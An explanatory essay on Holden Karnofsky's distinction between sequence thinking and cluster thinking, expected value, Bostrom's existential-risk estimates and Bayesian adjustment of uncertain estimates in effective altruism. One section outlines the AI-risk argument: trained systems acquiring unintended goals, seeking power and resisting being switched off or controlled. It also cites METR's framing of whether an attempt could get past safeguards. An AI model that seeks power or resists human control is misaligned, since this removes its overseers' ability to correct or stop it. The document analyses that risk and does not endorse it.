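# Sequence thinking versus cluster thinking in effective altruist reasoning about AI

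## Effective altruism, expected value and the argument about AI risk

Sequence thinking and cluster thinking are two styles of decision-making that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker makes a best guess on each question in a chain and accepts whatever conclusion follows, while a cluster thinker consults several perspectives and limits the weight given to uncertain ones. The distinction comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Some of them have concluded that keeping advanced artificial intelligence from escaping human control is one of the best uses of money and careers. Nobody has seen that catastrophe happen, so the case for working on it depends heavily on argument, and several writers whom effective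 altruists read closely have questioned how far to trust arguments of this kind.

Seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the movement's name by vote in December 2011, according to the philosopher William MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). The Centre defines effective altruism as using evidence and reason to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on what is found. MacAskill adds that effective altruists count everyone's wellbeing equally, at least as a working hypothesis, and that the definition leaves open how much anyone ought to give. He counts rigorous argument and theoretical models as evidence, as well as experiments, because there are questions no randomised trial can answer, such as how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next two centuries.

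GiveWell is older than the term "effective altruism". It began with eight friends in the finance industry who looked for good charities in their spare time and found that useful information was rarely public. In 2007 two of them, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs and raised $300,000 from former co-workers to do the research full time, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. They looked for charities backed by good evidence, and came to recommend mainly health programmes in poor countries.

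A wider search began in 2011, when GiveWell met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who were starting a foundation called Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the partners set up GiveWell Labs to look into any cause, anywhere, that seemed unusually promising. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive until 2023, according to GiveWell's *Former Members of the Board of Directors*. Open Philanthropy had directed over $4 billion by mid-2025, and that November it took the name Coefficient Giving. It has funded work on AI safety since 2015.

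The two organisations face different problems of evidence. GiveWell can count nets and children treated. Coefficient Giving (2025) compares causes by their importance, how little money they already attract and how much progress more money could buy. It acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants helps less when the goal is, for example, to lower the probability of a global catastrophe. In those cases, its staff rely more on qualitative judgement.

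### Expected value

Effective altruists usually compare uncertain options by expected value, which is the sum of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take a donor with $55,000. GiveWell (2021), in estimates that it last revised in November 2025, puts the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about $5,500, so the gift would save about ten lives. Now imagine a medical research project that could use the same money. It has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing, a 9 per cent chance of saving 50 lives and a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Its expected value is

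0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 50 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.5 lives.

By this measure, the research is better than the nets, although it will most likely save nobody. More than two thirds of the total comes from the least likely outcome. Many people accept this. A donor who made hundreds of unrelated gifts like this should expect to save more lives through research than through nets, because the rare successes would make up for the failures.

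Suppose the donor then notices a one-in-a-trillion chance that the project secures a future for 10²³ people. This adds a hundred billion lives to the expected value, so the other terms no longer matter. If the donor distrusts the probability and cuts it by a further factor of a million, the new term is still worth 100,000 lives, ten thousand times as much as the nets. The donor could cut it again, but each cut is a guess, and the arithmetic gives no reason to stop at one rather than another. The appeal to averages doesn't help either, because even at the original odds the donor would need to make about a trillion such gifts to expect a single success.

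The figure for malaria nets could be wrong too. GiveWell says its estimates are often highly uncertain. Its estimates for two March 2024 grants to a single malaria medicine programme differed by a factor of about two, from about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, to $6,500 in Togo. But the one-in-a-trillion figure could be off by a factor of a million, or the real chance could be zero, and the donor has no past cases to check it against.

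### Inside and outside views

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of past cases while working on a school textbook. In the 1970s he assembled a team to design a curriculum on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, each member estimated in writing how long a finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also ranked their team slightly below average. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the book took eight more years, and that by then the education ministry had lost interest in it.

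Fox had known all this and had still given an estimate close to everyone else's. Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the two ways of forecasting the inside view and the outside view. Someone who takes the inside view reasons from the causes at work in the case, such as the chapters already written and the pace so far, while someone who takes the outside view starts from what happened in similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view's reliance on plans and scenarios.

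Kahneman writes that the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome was a fluke, so he does not treat the textbook case as proof. His general reason for taking the outside view is that a plan can fail in many ways, most of them too improbable for the planner to foresee, though at least one is likely to occur. The same reason applies to a long argument, because a person can check every step and still miss a consideration that nobody wrote down.

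Effective altruists have stretched the term "outside view". In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky counts expert opinion as an outside view, along with the historical record of decisions that look similar on the surface. This broader usage lets forecasters take an outside view on almost any question, but with less rigour, because Kahneman's advice holds only if the forecaster picks the right class of cases. That class is obvious for a textbook, but machines more capable than people have no precedent. A forecaster who groups them with past technologies, most of which societies learned to manage, would get the opposite answer from one who groups them with encounters in which a stronger group displaced a weaker one.

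### Existential risk and longtermism

The enormous number in the donor's sum comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimated how many people could live if humanity spread beyond Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, the region could hold 10²³ at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom's other estimate, which allows for minds running on computers, is about 10²⁹ lives a second. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand trillion, but Bostrom wrote that the exact numbers mattered less than the fact that they were huge.

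At first sight the lesson is to hurry. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, drew another one. An existential risk, on his definition, is a risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use a settled region for just one billion, then raising the chance of ever getting there by one percentage point would be worth as much as arriving ten million years sooner. So a utilitarian who wants the greatest total of wellbeing should put safety ahead of speed, and indeed ahead of everything else. (Later writers who speak of "astronomical waste" usually mean the loss from never expanding at all, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.)

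This paper became a founding text of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, a version for general readers, makes the simpler argument that a civilisation can solve its other problems only if it survives.

The strength of the conclusion depends on whether creating a happy person counts as a gain, as Bostrom's calculation assumes. Many people reject that and care only about those who exist or will exist anyway. On such a view, Bostrom allowed, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each living person, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not override every other aim. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so anyone who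 thinks the danger is substantial can still treat it as a large cause without counting the people who might one day live in space.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, raised a different condition in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Cotra said that a long future also has to become a safe one. If every later century carries its own serious chance of extinction, surviving this one does much less for the generations after it. Cotra and her colleagues were not convinced that a long but ordinary future on Earth would make existential risk the first priority.

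The size of the estimates is disputed. Bostrom later calculated that the expected loss from an existential catastrophe would be more than 10¹⁶ lives, even without counting space settlement or digital minds. On that estimate, lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad opens *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* with that passage and sets out to show how such figures became inflated.

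### The argument about AI

The argument for AI risk is a short chain of claims: very capable AI is coming, it may pursue goals that we did not intend, and it may then gain power over us, which would be an enormous loss.

The first link in the argument was once the most speculative. In 2016, after talking to technical advisers, Karnofsky thought it reasonable to put a 10 per cent probability on "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, within twenty years. Ten years later, the *June 2026 progress report* from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, described AI agents that can recreate complex computer programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks. One can still argue about how far and how fast the trend will continue, but the claim that highly capable systems are coming is no longer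 very speculative.

The second link concerns how developers make these systems. They train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than writing its goals line by line. A system that behaves well in training may have picked up an aim that matches the intended one in the situations it has met so far but can lead to different behaviour in new ones.

Power is useful for almost any purpose. A system with a goal is more likely to reach it if it has money and computers and nobody can switch it off, so it may have reason to resist human control even if it doesn't hate people. Whether it could succeed is a separate question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* divides the evidence into means (what harm AI agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards).

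The next step in the argument is that permanently losing control of the future to machines could meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived, because it could cut off most of what humanity might have become. The astronomical numbers enter the argument at this step. A donor also needs the easily overlooked premise that money or work today can lower the danger. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, later split the argument into numbered premises and gave each one a probability.

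Most of this is inside-view reasoning. It works from causes to conclusions about an unprecedented kind of event, with a payoff large enough to swamp any ordinary comparison. Those features do not make it false, but they mean that a mistake could be serious and hard to notice, a worry that recurs in the writing of people who take the argument seriously. Karnofsky and Cotra both helped decide where Open Philanthropy's money went. Cotra led its technical AI safety programme in 2024 and now assesses the risk of losing control of AI, according to METR's staff page *Ajeya Cotra*. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blogs, Slate Star Codex and its successor Astral Codex Ten, are widely followed by effective altruists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s and distrusts several of the standard reasons for discounting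 such warnings.

Someone who goes through the chain of reasoning carefully may find no fault in it. Karnofsky defended granting that the reasoning looks sound but adding, "I'm not placing much weight on it anyway," a reply that many people find maddening. He wrote that to change his mind, the other person would have to make the argument less uncertain, not just show that it had no visible flaw. A reader may see this as an excuse for ignoring unwelcome conclusions, or as what sensible people do whenever a clever stranger proves something outlandish. This leaves open how far one should act on an argument in which one can find no flaw.

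## Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky wrote his June 2014 essay to explain GiveWell's way of choosing between options, which puzzled some of its readers. GiveWell's staff scored options on several criteria, roughly from poor to excellent, and preferred those that did well on many of them. Their goal was to do as much good as possible with each dollar, and the obvious way to do that is to convert every benefit into one unit and choose the largest total. They were also considering animal suffering, global catastrophes, American intellectual property law and health in poor countries together, without first deciding how much an animal's suffering matters or how much weight the far future deserves. Many other effective altruists had firm opinions on those questions and chose their causes accordingly.

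In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky traced the difference to the two styles of thinking. A sequence thinker combines a chain of best guesses into a single model of the world, whereas a cluster thinker looks at the decision through several models. Some may be elaborate and others only a resemblance, such as "this looks like plans that have gone badly before". Each model supports one option, and the cluster thinker weighs these conclusions against one another without trying to merge the models. A cluster thinker can therefore reach a decision without forming many beliefs, and may be fairly sure which charity to support while having no settled opinion on how likely its plan is to work.

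Karnofsky regarded both styles as rough substitutes for an ideal way of reasoning that nobody can fully carry out. He also doubted that there are many pure sequence thinkers. The closest example he gave was the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks ways of improving the world using their benefit-cost ratios. Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objected in the comments that a panel of economists sets the final ranking and often departs from the order of the ratios. Karnofsky replied that the project's published reasoning was nearly all about the ratios, and that the panel did not seem to explain its changes.

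### Robustness, sandboxing and regression to normality

The cluster thinker weights verdicts by their robustness, meaning how likely they are to hold up given more information and better thinking. Robustness is different from precision, since someone can calculate a figure to three decimal places from a model that leaves out the most important factor.

Sinick's *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* (2014) borrows an example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, in which an urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. A person might put the chance of drawing black at 50 per cent before drawing any balls, and still put it at 50 per cent after drawing 1,000 and finding about half of them black. The second estimate is much more robust. If every proportion seemed equally likely at the start, drawing ten black balls in a row would then raise the first estimate to about 92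 per cent, but the second only to about 50.5 per cent.

Karnofsky compared a 50 per cent chance that a coin lands heads with a 50 per cent chance that a charity fails for some reason the donor hasn't foreseen. Both appear as 0.5 in a chain of multiplied guesses, so the product looks the same whichever it contains. A sequence thinker who worries about this can lower the doubtful number, and will then trust the result as much as any other. Much of GiveWell's later work on its charity estimates follows this method. According to *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, staff mostly adjust the key inputs sceptically instead of taking the data at face value.

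Cluster thinkers instead cap the influence of an uncertain argument, however large the claimed stakes. Karnofsky called this sandboxing. If someone offers a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, the cluster thinker gives it no more weight than if the claimed factor had been ten. A cluster thinker can grant that the argument may well be right and still not let it determine the decision. Karnofsky's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), a technical companion to the essay, gives a mathematical reason why very uncertain models should carry little weight, whatever their conclusions.

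Regression to normality means demanding stronger support for a conclusion the stranger its practical implications are. A cluster thinker can include it by treating "what seems normal is good" as one perspective among others. Karnofsky thought it was only loosely connected to sandboxing. Someone could cap the weight of every uncertain argument without favoring convention, applying the same cap whether the argument supports doing the usual thing or something bizarre.

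A cluster thinker can still act on a calculation. Outside views are uncertain too, since experts have been wrong and long trends have ended suddenly, so a sufficiently robust estimate will outweigh them. In some science and engineering, a chain of calculation is enough, and the two styles give the same answer.

### The vaccine charity and the space charity

Karnofsky illustrated the difference with a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus. Charity B does basic research that might improve the odds that people eventually settle space.

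The sequence thinker begins by estimating how many lives each charity saves per dollar. For Charity A, the thinker halves the estimate because the costs may be understated and the evidence overstated, then halves it again in case the organisation is less competent than it looks. A quarter is left. Charity B gets much harsher treatment: a cut of 95 per cent because the calculation is so speculative, 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, 80 per cent because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and 95 per cent because charities like A have a better track record. Multiplying what remains after each cut gives

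0.05 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or one part in 8,000. Charity B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as Charity A's.

Karnofsky used letters for the amounts, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose Charity A saves a life for $5,000, which becomes $20,000 after the cuts. Charity B spends $1 million a year, and a year's work raises the probability of settling space by one in a billion. If success is worth 10²³ lives, Bostrom's figure for how many people our region of space could hold at one time, the raw estimate for Charity B is a hundred million lives per dollar. The four cuts together divide this by 8,000, leaving 12,500 lives per dollar, which is 250 million times as good as Charity A. The sequence thinker could apply all four cuts twice more and Charity B would still be nearly four times as good.

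The discount for expert opinion removes four fifths of the value, which seems severe. But expert opinion alone would reverse the result only if the sequence thinker multiplied by less than one in a billion, and hardly anybody trusts experts that much.

A cluster thinker uses the same facts. The estimate for Charity A is good and unlikely to be badly mistaken, which counts heavily in its favour. Charity B's estimate is still higher after the cuts, but this counts only a little because the estimate is so uncertain. The cluster thinker is also fairly confident that Charity A is the better organisation, that experts prefer it, and that charities of its kind have done better in the past. They choose Charity A.

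The two people differ in how they handle doubts, not in whether they use calculation or intuition. Both have calculated expected values and considered experts and track records. The sequence thinker converts a doubt into a probability and multiplies a huge number by it, while the cluster thinker weighs the doubt as a separate consideration. The cluster thinker may count the same evidence twice, though, if experts prefer the vaccine charity because of its track record. Karnofsky conceded a similar point about his technical model, which assumed that the perspectives were independent and so exaggerated how much an extra one adds.

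The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on the GiveWell essay, suspected that gaps this wide usually arise because people count future generations when they assess one cause but not when they assess another. Vaccinated children grow up, work and have children, so vaccines affect the long-run future too. Shulman thought the leading causes would not end up ten orders of magnitude apart if one made the most optimistic plausible case for each. Karnofsky agreed that the gap would shrink but could not tell by how much. The exercise requires guesses about things like the effect of malaria nets on the distant future, and a different guess could easily change which cause came out ahead. He added that cluster thinking had made him doubt claims of massive differences before he had thought about such indirect effects.

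### Why decide by cluster?

Karnofsky gave several arguments for using cluster thinking to make final decisions. He meant them to be weighed together, as in cluster thinking, with none decisive on its own.

A chain of reasoning can fail because of one bad step. Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, for example, has ten steps, each of which he thought 50 to 80 per cent likely. If a step that seemed 50 per cent likely really has a one in 100,000 chance, the final estimate is 50,000 times too high. Forgetting a necessary condition also makes the estimate too high, and is harder to spot. Karnofsky argued that such mistakes usually make plans look better than they are, and so make people too willing to abandon what is known to work. His argument is convincing for a plan that needs every step to succeed, but less so for an outcome that could come about by several routes, because the thinker may have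 forgotten one of them.

The cap on extreme verdicts also resembles what good forecasters do. Karnofsky cited Nate Silver's political forecasts and Philip Tetlock's research on expert judgement as evidence for combining models and letting none of them dominate. If one component of a forecasting program gave an answer ten billion times as large as the others, the programmer would look for a bug. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, argued instead that when two models disagree radically and seem equally trustworthy, the truth probably doesn't lie in the middle. He thought that one of the models was badly wrong and that the thinker should go back and find out which. Karnofsky agreed that this was often worth doing. Election forecasters can check how well their weighting worked every few years, which a donor comparing vaccines with space settlement can never do.

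Karnofsky gives the example of a drunk person who has found an argument that jumping from a height has high expected value. The person can try to allow for being drunk by discounting the benefit, but must choose the discount while drunk. A firm limit on what any uncertain argument can justify avoids this problem, because the limit holds whatever the argument contains. The same applies to a small child with a clever plan. Karnofsky granted that the comparison fits people less well the more rational they are relative to others, but he thought people easily overrate their own relative rationality, particularly if they judge rationality by what people say rather than by how well they achieve their goals.

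He also saw sequence thinking gone wrong in some of history's violent fanatics, who let a single overriding aim justify acts that violated their other principles. His example was the damage people have done because of Marxist reasoning. He thought the end could justify the means, but that worse means require a more robust case for the end, and that a larger promised benefit cannot make up for a weak case. He admitted that this defence is incomplete, because people can overestimate how robust their ideology is, and regression to normality can make them conform to terrible beliefs, as it would have led someone in a slave-owning society to accept slavery.

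Karnofsky expected most of the effect of a donation to come through consequences that nobody has thought of, and a list of foreseen outcomes is little help in predicting those. Outside views may do better. In his experience, people who keep to common-sense morality often get good results they hadn't expected, and people who break with it often get bad ones. He also thought that expert opinion is often a good guide to where the arguments one hasn't yet considered will lead. He offered these impressions without data. The point about experts is plausible where people have spent careers on a question and seen considerations that a newcomer misses, but it is weaker when the question is too new for anyone to have that experience.

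Another argument comes from financial markets. An amateur who thinks a share is cheap should assume that professionals have noticed it and know something the amateur doesn't. In GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), Karnofsky had applied this idea to doing good. People who solve problems often earn money, recognition or pride for it, so somebody has probably taken the easiest opportunities already. He had come to believe this gradually, through failed searches for neglected causes. In 2012 GiveWell's staff could find no major foundation working on meta-research, the study of how to make research more reliable, but they later found several major funders. Programmes to detect asteroids, which sound like a cause only eccentrics would support, were already spending tens of millions of dollars. According to the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, American government funding for biodefence had grown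 from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in the 2010 budget.

So someone who knows little about a subject and finds an extraordinary bargain in it should suspect a mistake, though less strongly as they learn more. Karnofsky still thought that good opportunities remained, that some causes were badly underfunded, and that almost no philanthropists compared causes systematically. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, added that charity has no common unit of value like prices in a stock market. Someone who cares nearly as much about insects as about large animals will find plenty of neglected opportunities, because few other people are looking for them. Karnofsky accepted this but replied that if a bargain exists only because someone's values are so unusual, that is some reason to doubt those values.

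The argument he expected to persuade the fewest people concerns learning. He had noticed that heavy users of sequence thinking tend to settle on a best guess and act on it when they should be looking for reasons to revise it. Their models often depend on one dominant quantity that nobody can learn much about, such as the value of space settlement, so the same debate continues for years. A cluster thinker has many smaller uncertainties to investigate, and resolving any of them could change the decision. The cap also means that people who argue for speculative causes cannot persuade a cluster thinker by claiming a bigger payoff, so they have to do more research.

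Karnofsky did not claim these ideas were original, and he named several forerunners. Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell analyst, had argued for relying on many independent weak arguments instead of one relatively strong one. The philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed in *Common sense as a prior* (2013) starting from what a broad group of trustworthy people would conclude if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommended in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) that forecasters combine several outside views, then adjust the result with an inside view where they have real knowledge. The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in *Beware brittle arguments* (2013) that a case built on several uncertain propositions is usually too weak to overturn a broad pattern, such as the benefits of economic growth.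 A cluster thinker should not count these as four independent views, because Sinick and Beckstead had both worked at GiveWell and Beckstead wrote that many of the ideas ultimately came from Karnofsky.

### The uses of sequence thinking

Although Karnofsky argued for cluster thinking, he thought the world had a greater need for more sequence thinking. He felt that effective altruists regress to normality too little, but that most people do it far too much. Somebody has to set aside custom, precedent and expert opinion long enough to see where an argument leads. Many scientific breakthroughs seem to have begun this way, and the expert opinion that cluster thinkers rely on heavily comes partly from people who used sequence thinking.

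His own record supports this. In the GiveWell essay, he listed ideas he had first resisted but later considered extremely important: that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, that letting workers move more freely could bring large gains, and that the catastrophic risks that most worried people focused on the long-term future deserved attention. Each had looked to him like a naive chain of logic, but he later found that their proponents had done much more research than he had supposed. This is a serious problem for sandboxing, because a cluster thinker has to judge how robust an argument is before knowing how much work went into it, and an outsider can easily set the cap on its weight too low.

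Sequence thinking is also easier to discuss. A critic can point to the step that seems wrong, whereas a cluster thinker often cannot say which past experiences shaped a judgement or how much each one mattered. Karnofsky believed that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had done more good by making its staff state and debate their views than by showing that one top charity beat another. People who favoured sequence thinking had often pressed him to spell out his reasons, and he had rarely regretted doing so.

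Sequence thinking can also lead to deeper understanding. In Karnofsky's experience, sequence thinkers ask naive questions about a new subject, and their early opinions are worse than those of cluster thinkers. But they improve more with study, and can eventually make good predictions in unprecedented situations, where outside views are little help. Putting everything on one scale also helps counter scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a disaster whether it affects thousands of people or millions.

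He was less sure of the common belief that explicit models protect people from bias. A person who has to guess the value of space settlement is still relying on intuition, in an area where intuition is poor. If a model contains enough such guesses, the person can often reach any conclusion they like.

Karnofsky therefore advised using sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the decision. He suggested building the most complete chain of reasoning possible, then treating its conclusion as one perspective among several. GiveWell's staff did this by putting a lot of effort into tracing how a charity's activities save lives, then giving the resulting figure limited weight in their recommendations.

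Someone who wants to change a cluster thinker's mind should take a similar approach. The basic case for giving in poor countries is that people there are much worse off and helping them costs less. Karnofsky took this case more seriously after learning that people he respected mostly agreed with it, that cost estimates were still impressive after sceptical checking, and that aid agencies had been behind the eradication of smallpox. These facts made it less likely that the argument had a flaw he couldn't see, though none of them repaired a flaw in it.

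Karnofsky allowed a large exception to the rule of deciding by cluster thinking. He thought that new and promising ideas are usually flawed in their first form but often contain something important. So it can be worth betting on an idea one believes is probably wrong, if the bet helps people test and improve the idea and does not crowd out a more promising one. GiveWell began as such a bet. Its founders thought they were probably wrong about many things, and the charities it recommended in 2006 and 2007 did not have the impact that its over-optimistic figures suggested. Supporting those charities was still valuable, in his view, because it brought attention to an organisation that was quickly improving. Likewise, a person can promote the philosopher Peter Singer's case for giving much more to charity without giving as much as his arguments literally require.

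A person with few resources should make very few of these bets. An organisation that influences a lot of money can back several causes at once, even if the arguments for them rest on contradictory assumptions. So a funder who doubts a speculative argument may still have good reason to spend money on it. The doubt limits the size of the bet, and the funder is now paying partly to find out whether the argument is right. Such bets work best when the funder can learn something within a few years. GiveWell could visit charities and read new studies, while an organisation that promotes space settlement may get little useful feedback in its founders' lifetimes.

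### Objections from readers

Readers questioned weak points in the GiveWell essay within days. Karnofsky had suggested that cluster thinkers who give a single unconvincing reason for a belief may be weighing many considerations that they can't easily list. Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, liked the point but noticed that it also describes rationalisation, in which a person who loses one argument produces another. She asked how one could tell the difference, in oneself or in other people.

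Karnofsky answered that it is often hard and that he got it wrong in both directions. He gave such people intermediate weight until he knew more, and he wished that sequence thinkers were slower to dismiss someone who was otherwise credible. Beckstead was at least as worried about his own rationalising. If he had ten arguments for a view and a critic refuted one, he could always say that nine were left. He thought that a good cluster thinker should re-examine the other arguments whenever criticism seriously weakens one. This is sensible advice, but it depends on the honesty of the person who most wants to keep the view. Karnofsky accepted that sequence thinking has an advantage here, at least for people who seek out criticism, because others can inspect its steps.

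Robert Wiblin, later the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected to sandboxing with a story about astronomy. Donors who believe the solar system is all there is give a space settlement charity five out of five for potential impact, but still choose a charity that helps people now. Then astronomers discover a hundred billion galaxies, each with a hundred billion stars, making space 10²² times as large as anyone thought. The donors reassess the space charity, give it five out of five again, and reject it by about the same margin.

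Karnofsky did not find this reaction peculiar. He thought an ideal reasoner who maximised expected value could easily respond the same way, and he referred Wiblin to the technical companion. The best defence is probably that donors have learned from the astronomers only that there is far more space to settle, and nothing new about whether this charity can help anyone settle it. If that link was too weak to support a decision, having more space to settle does not strengthen it. Still, a donor who thought the link merely doubtful would have reason to be uneasy about a scale that stops at five.

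Wiblin also conjectured that cluster thinking may improve the typical result, because one mistake cannot ruin it, but that when it fails, it will do so by ignoring an insight much more important than the rest. Its rare failures would therefore come where the stakes are highest. Suppose a funder considers 100 speculative proposals that cost one unit each. Ninety-nine would achieve nothing and one would do 1,000 units of good. A funder who rejects them all is right 99 times out of 100 but gives up a net gain of 900 units from funding them all.

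Karnofsky disagreed that cluster thinking does worse on average. He meant the drunk person and the fanatic as examples of sequence thinking that is clearly irrational, not just wrong most of the time. In Wiblin's picture, bad ideas only waste money. If one of the ninety-nine failures would instead do 1,000 units of harm, funding everything leaves the world 100 units worse off, and the cautious funder comes out ahead. So the dispute depends partly on how often strange ideas are very valuable and how often they are dangerous, and neither man had figures for that. Wiblin acknowledged that sequence thinkers are open to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to require an absurd action. Nobody he knew wanted to use only one style, but he wanted more sequence thinking because he was more worried about people who ignore scale, including effective altruists.

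Beckstead objected that certainty seemed to count for too much and importance for too little. In one of his examples, refusing to do something would indisputably be weird, rude and against company policy, and the only reason to refuse is that doing it might somehow cause a nuclear meltdown. He wanted a way of deciding that would let him refuse. He also imagined a very transparent opera charity, run by excellent people and able to use more money, competing with a vaccination charity that was average or fairly good in those respects. A method that adds up scores might favour the opera charity, although saving children's lives matters much more.

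Karnofsky replied that he meant certainty only to limit the weight of a consideration, not to set it. An extraordinarily uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and a highly certain one can override everything else. He thought this largely dealt with the opera charity, and it does, because there is little doubt that vaccines save lives or that this is important. It deals with the meltdown only in some cases. If an engineer can describe how the accident would happen, the danger should easily outweigh good manners. If people can say only that a meltdown is conceivable, the limit applies, however terrible the accident would be. Karnofsky admitted that he had not defined robustness very precisely, so two people who accept his rule can still disagree about how much weight a particular danger can be given.

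## How much weight an uncertain estimate should get

Three years before the essay on cluster thinking, Karnofsky tried to show mathematically why a rough estimate should count for less than a solid one. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compared a new restaurant with three online reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant more, but anyone who goes by the highest average would have to pick the new one.

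BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, avoided this mistake by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three perfect reviews then scores

(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 ≈ 3.97,

while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70. The imaginary reviews matter less as real ones come in. They act as a prior, meaning what a person believes before seeing the evidence at hand, and statisticians call the combination of the two a Bayesian adjustment. The choice of ten was a judgement call. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a larger number, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched.

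Nobody can count reviews of a charity's impact, so Karnofsky judged an estimate's reliability by its likely error. Suppose the values of possible actions follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1, and somebody estimates one action's value at 10. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out how to adjust the estimate. The adjusted value is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean of zero, with each weighted by one divided by the square of its standard deviation. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the adjusted value is 8. It falls to 5 with an error of 1, and to about 0.1 with an error of 10.

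In Pascal's mugging, the extreme case, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people. Someone who gives the threat a 0.01 per cent chance of being real multiplies the harm by 0.0001, but the stranger can always raise the expected harm by naming a bigger number. Karnofsky assumed instead that a claim of size X has an error of about X, because the true value could easily be zero or 2X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). This is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so a larger threat should count for less.

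Donors often cut a speculative estimate to 10 or 1 per cent of its original value and consider this conservative. Karnofsky complained that they choose the cut without considering how rough the estimate is or how far it lies from anything in their experience. In his example, the claim of 1,000 needs to be divided by a million.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that raw estimates need adjusting. He thought the post's objections applied to careless calculation rather than to expected value itself. Amodei answered that the problem was more general. Maximising expected value may be the right goal, but people who write down probabilities and payoffs are tempted to believe the result, even when they know how crude the inputs were.

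The adjustment also depends heavily on the prior. David Barry, another reader, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the top 5 per cent of charities of its kind. A typical charity of that kind would then spend about $4,500 per life if the middle 95 per cent differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Barry later noticed he should have adjusted the $100 figure as well, but the example shows how far two reasonable people could disagree before looking at any particular charity.

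### A formula for combining models

*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, the technical companion to the 2014 essay, extends the idea to any number of models. Each model i gives an estimate eᵢ of an action's value. Karnofsky then imagined improving the model, adding whatever it had missed, until it gave the answer that a wiser and better-informed person would get. Nobody knows that answer in advance, but one can judge how far it might be from eᵢ. The uncertainty uᵢ is the standard deviation of that judgement. If the errors follow bell curves and are unrelated to one another, the combined estimate is

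E = Σ(eᵢ / uᵢ²) / Σ(1 / uᵢ²).

Uncertainty about an estimate is different from risk in the outcome. A coin flip that pays $100 on heads has an expected value of $50, so an investor who has won only a third of past bets should still accept it. But the same investor has reason to turn down a stake in a little-known company whose $50 value is only a rough guess.

Now take a prior of 1 with an uncertainty of 1, and a speculative estimate of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 1,000. Together they give

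(1/1² + 1,000/1,000²) / (1/1² + 1/1,000²) ≈ 1.001.

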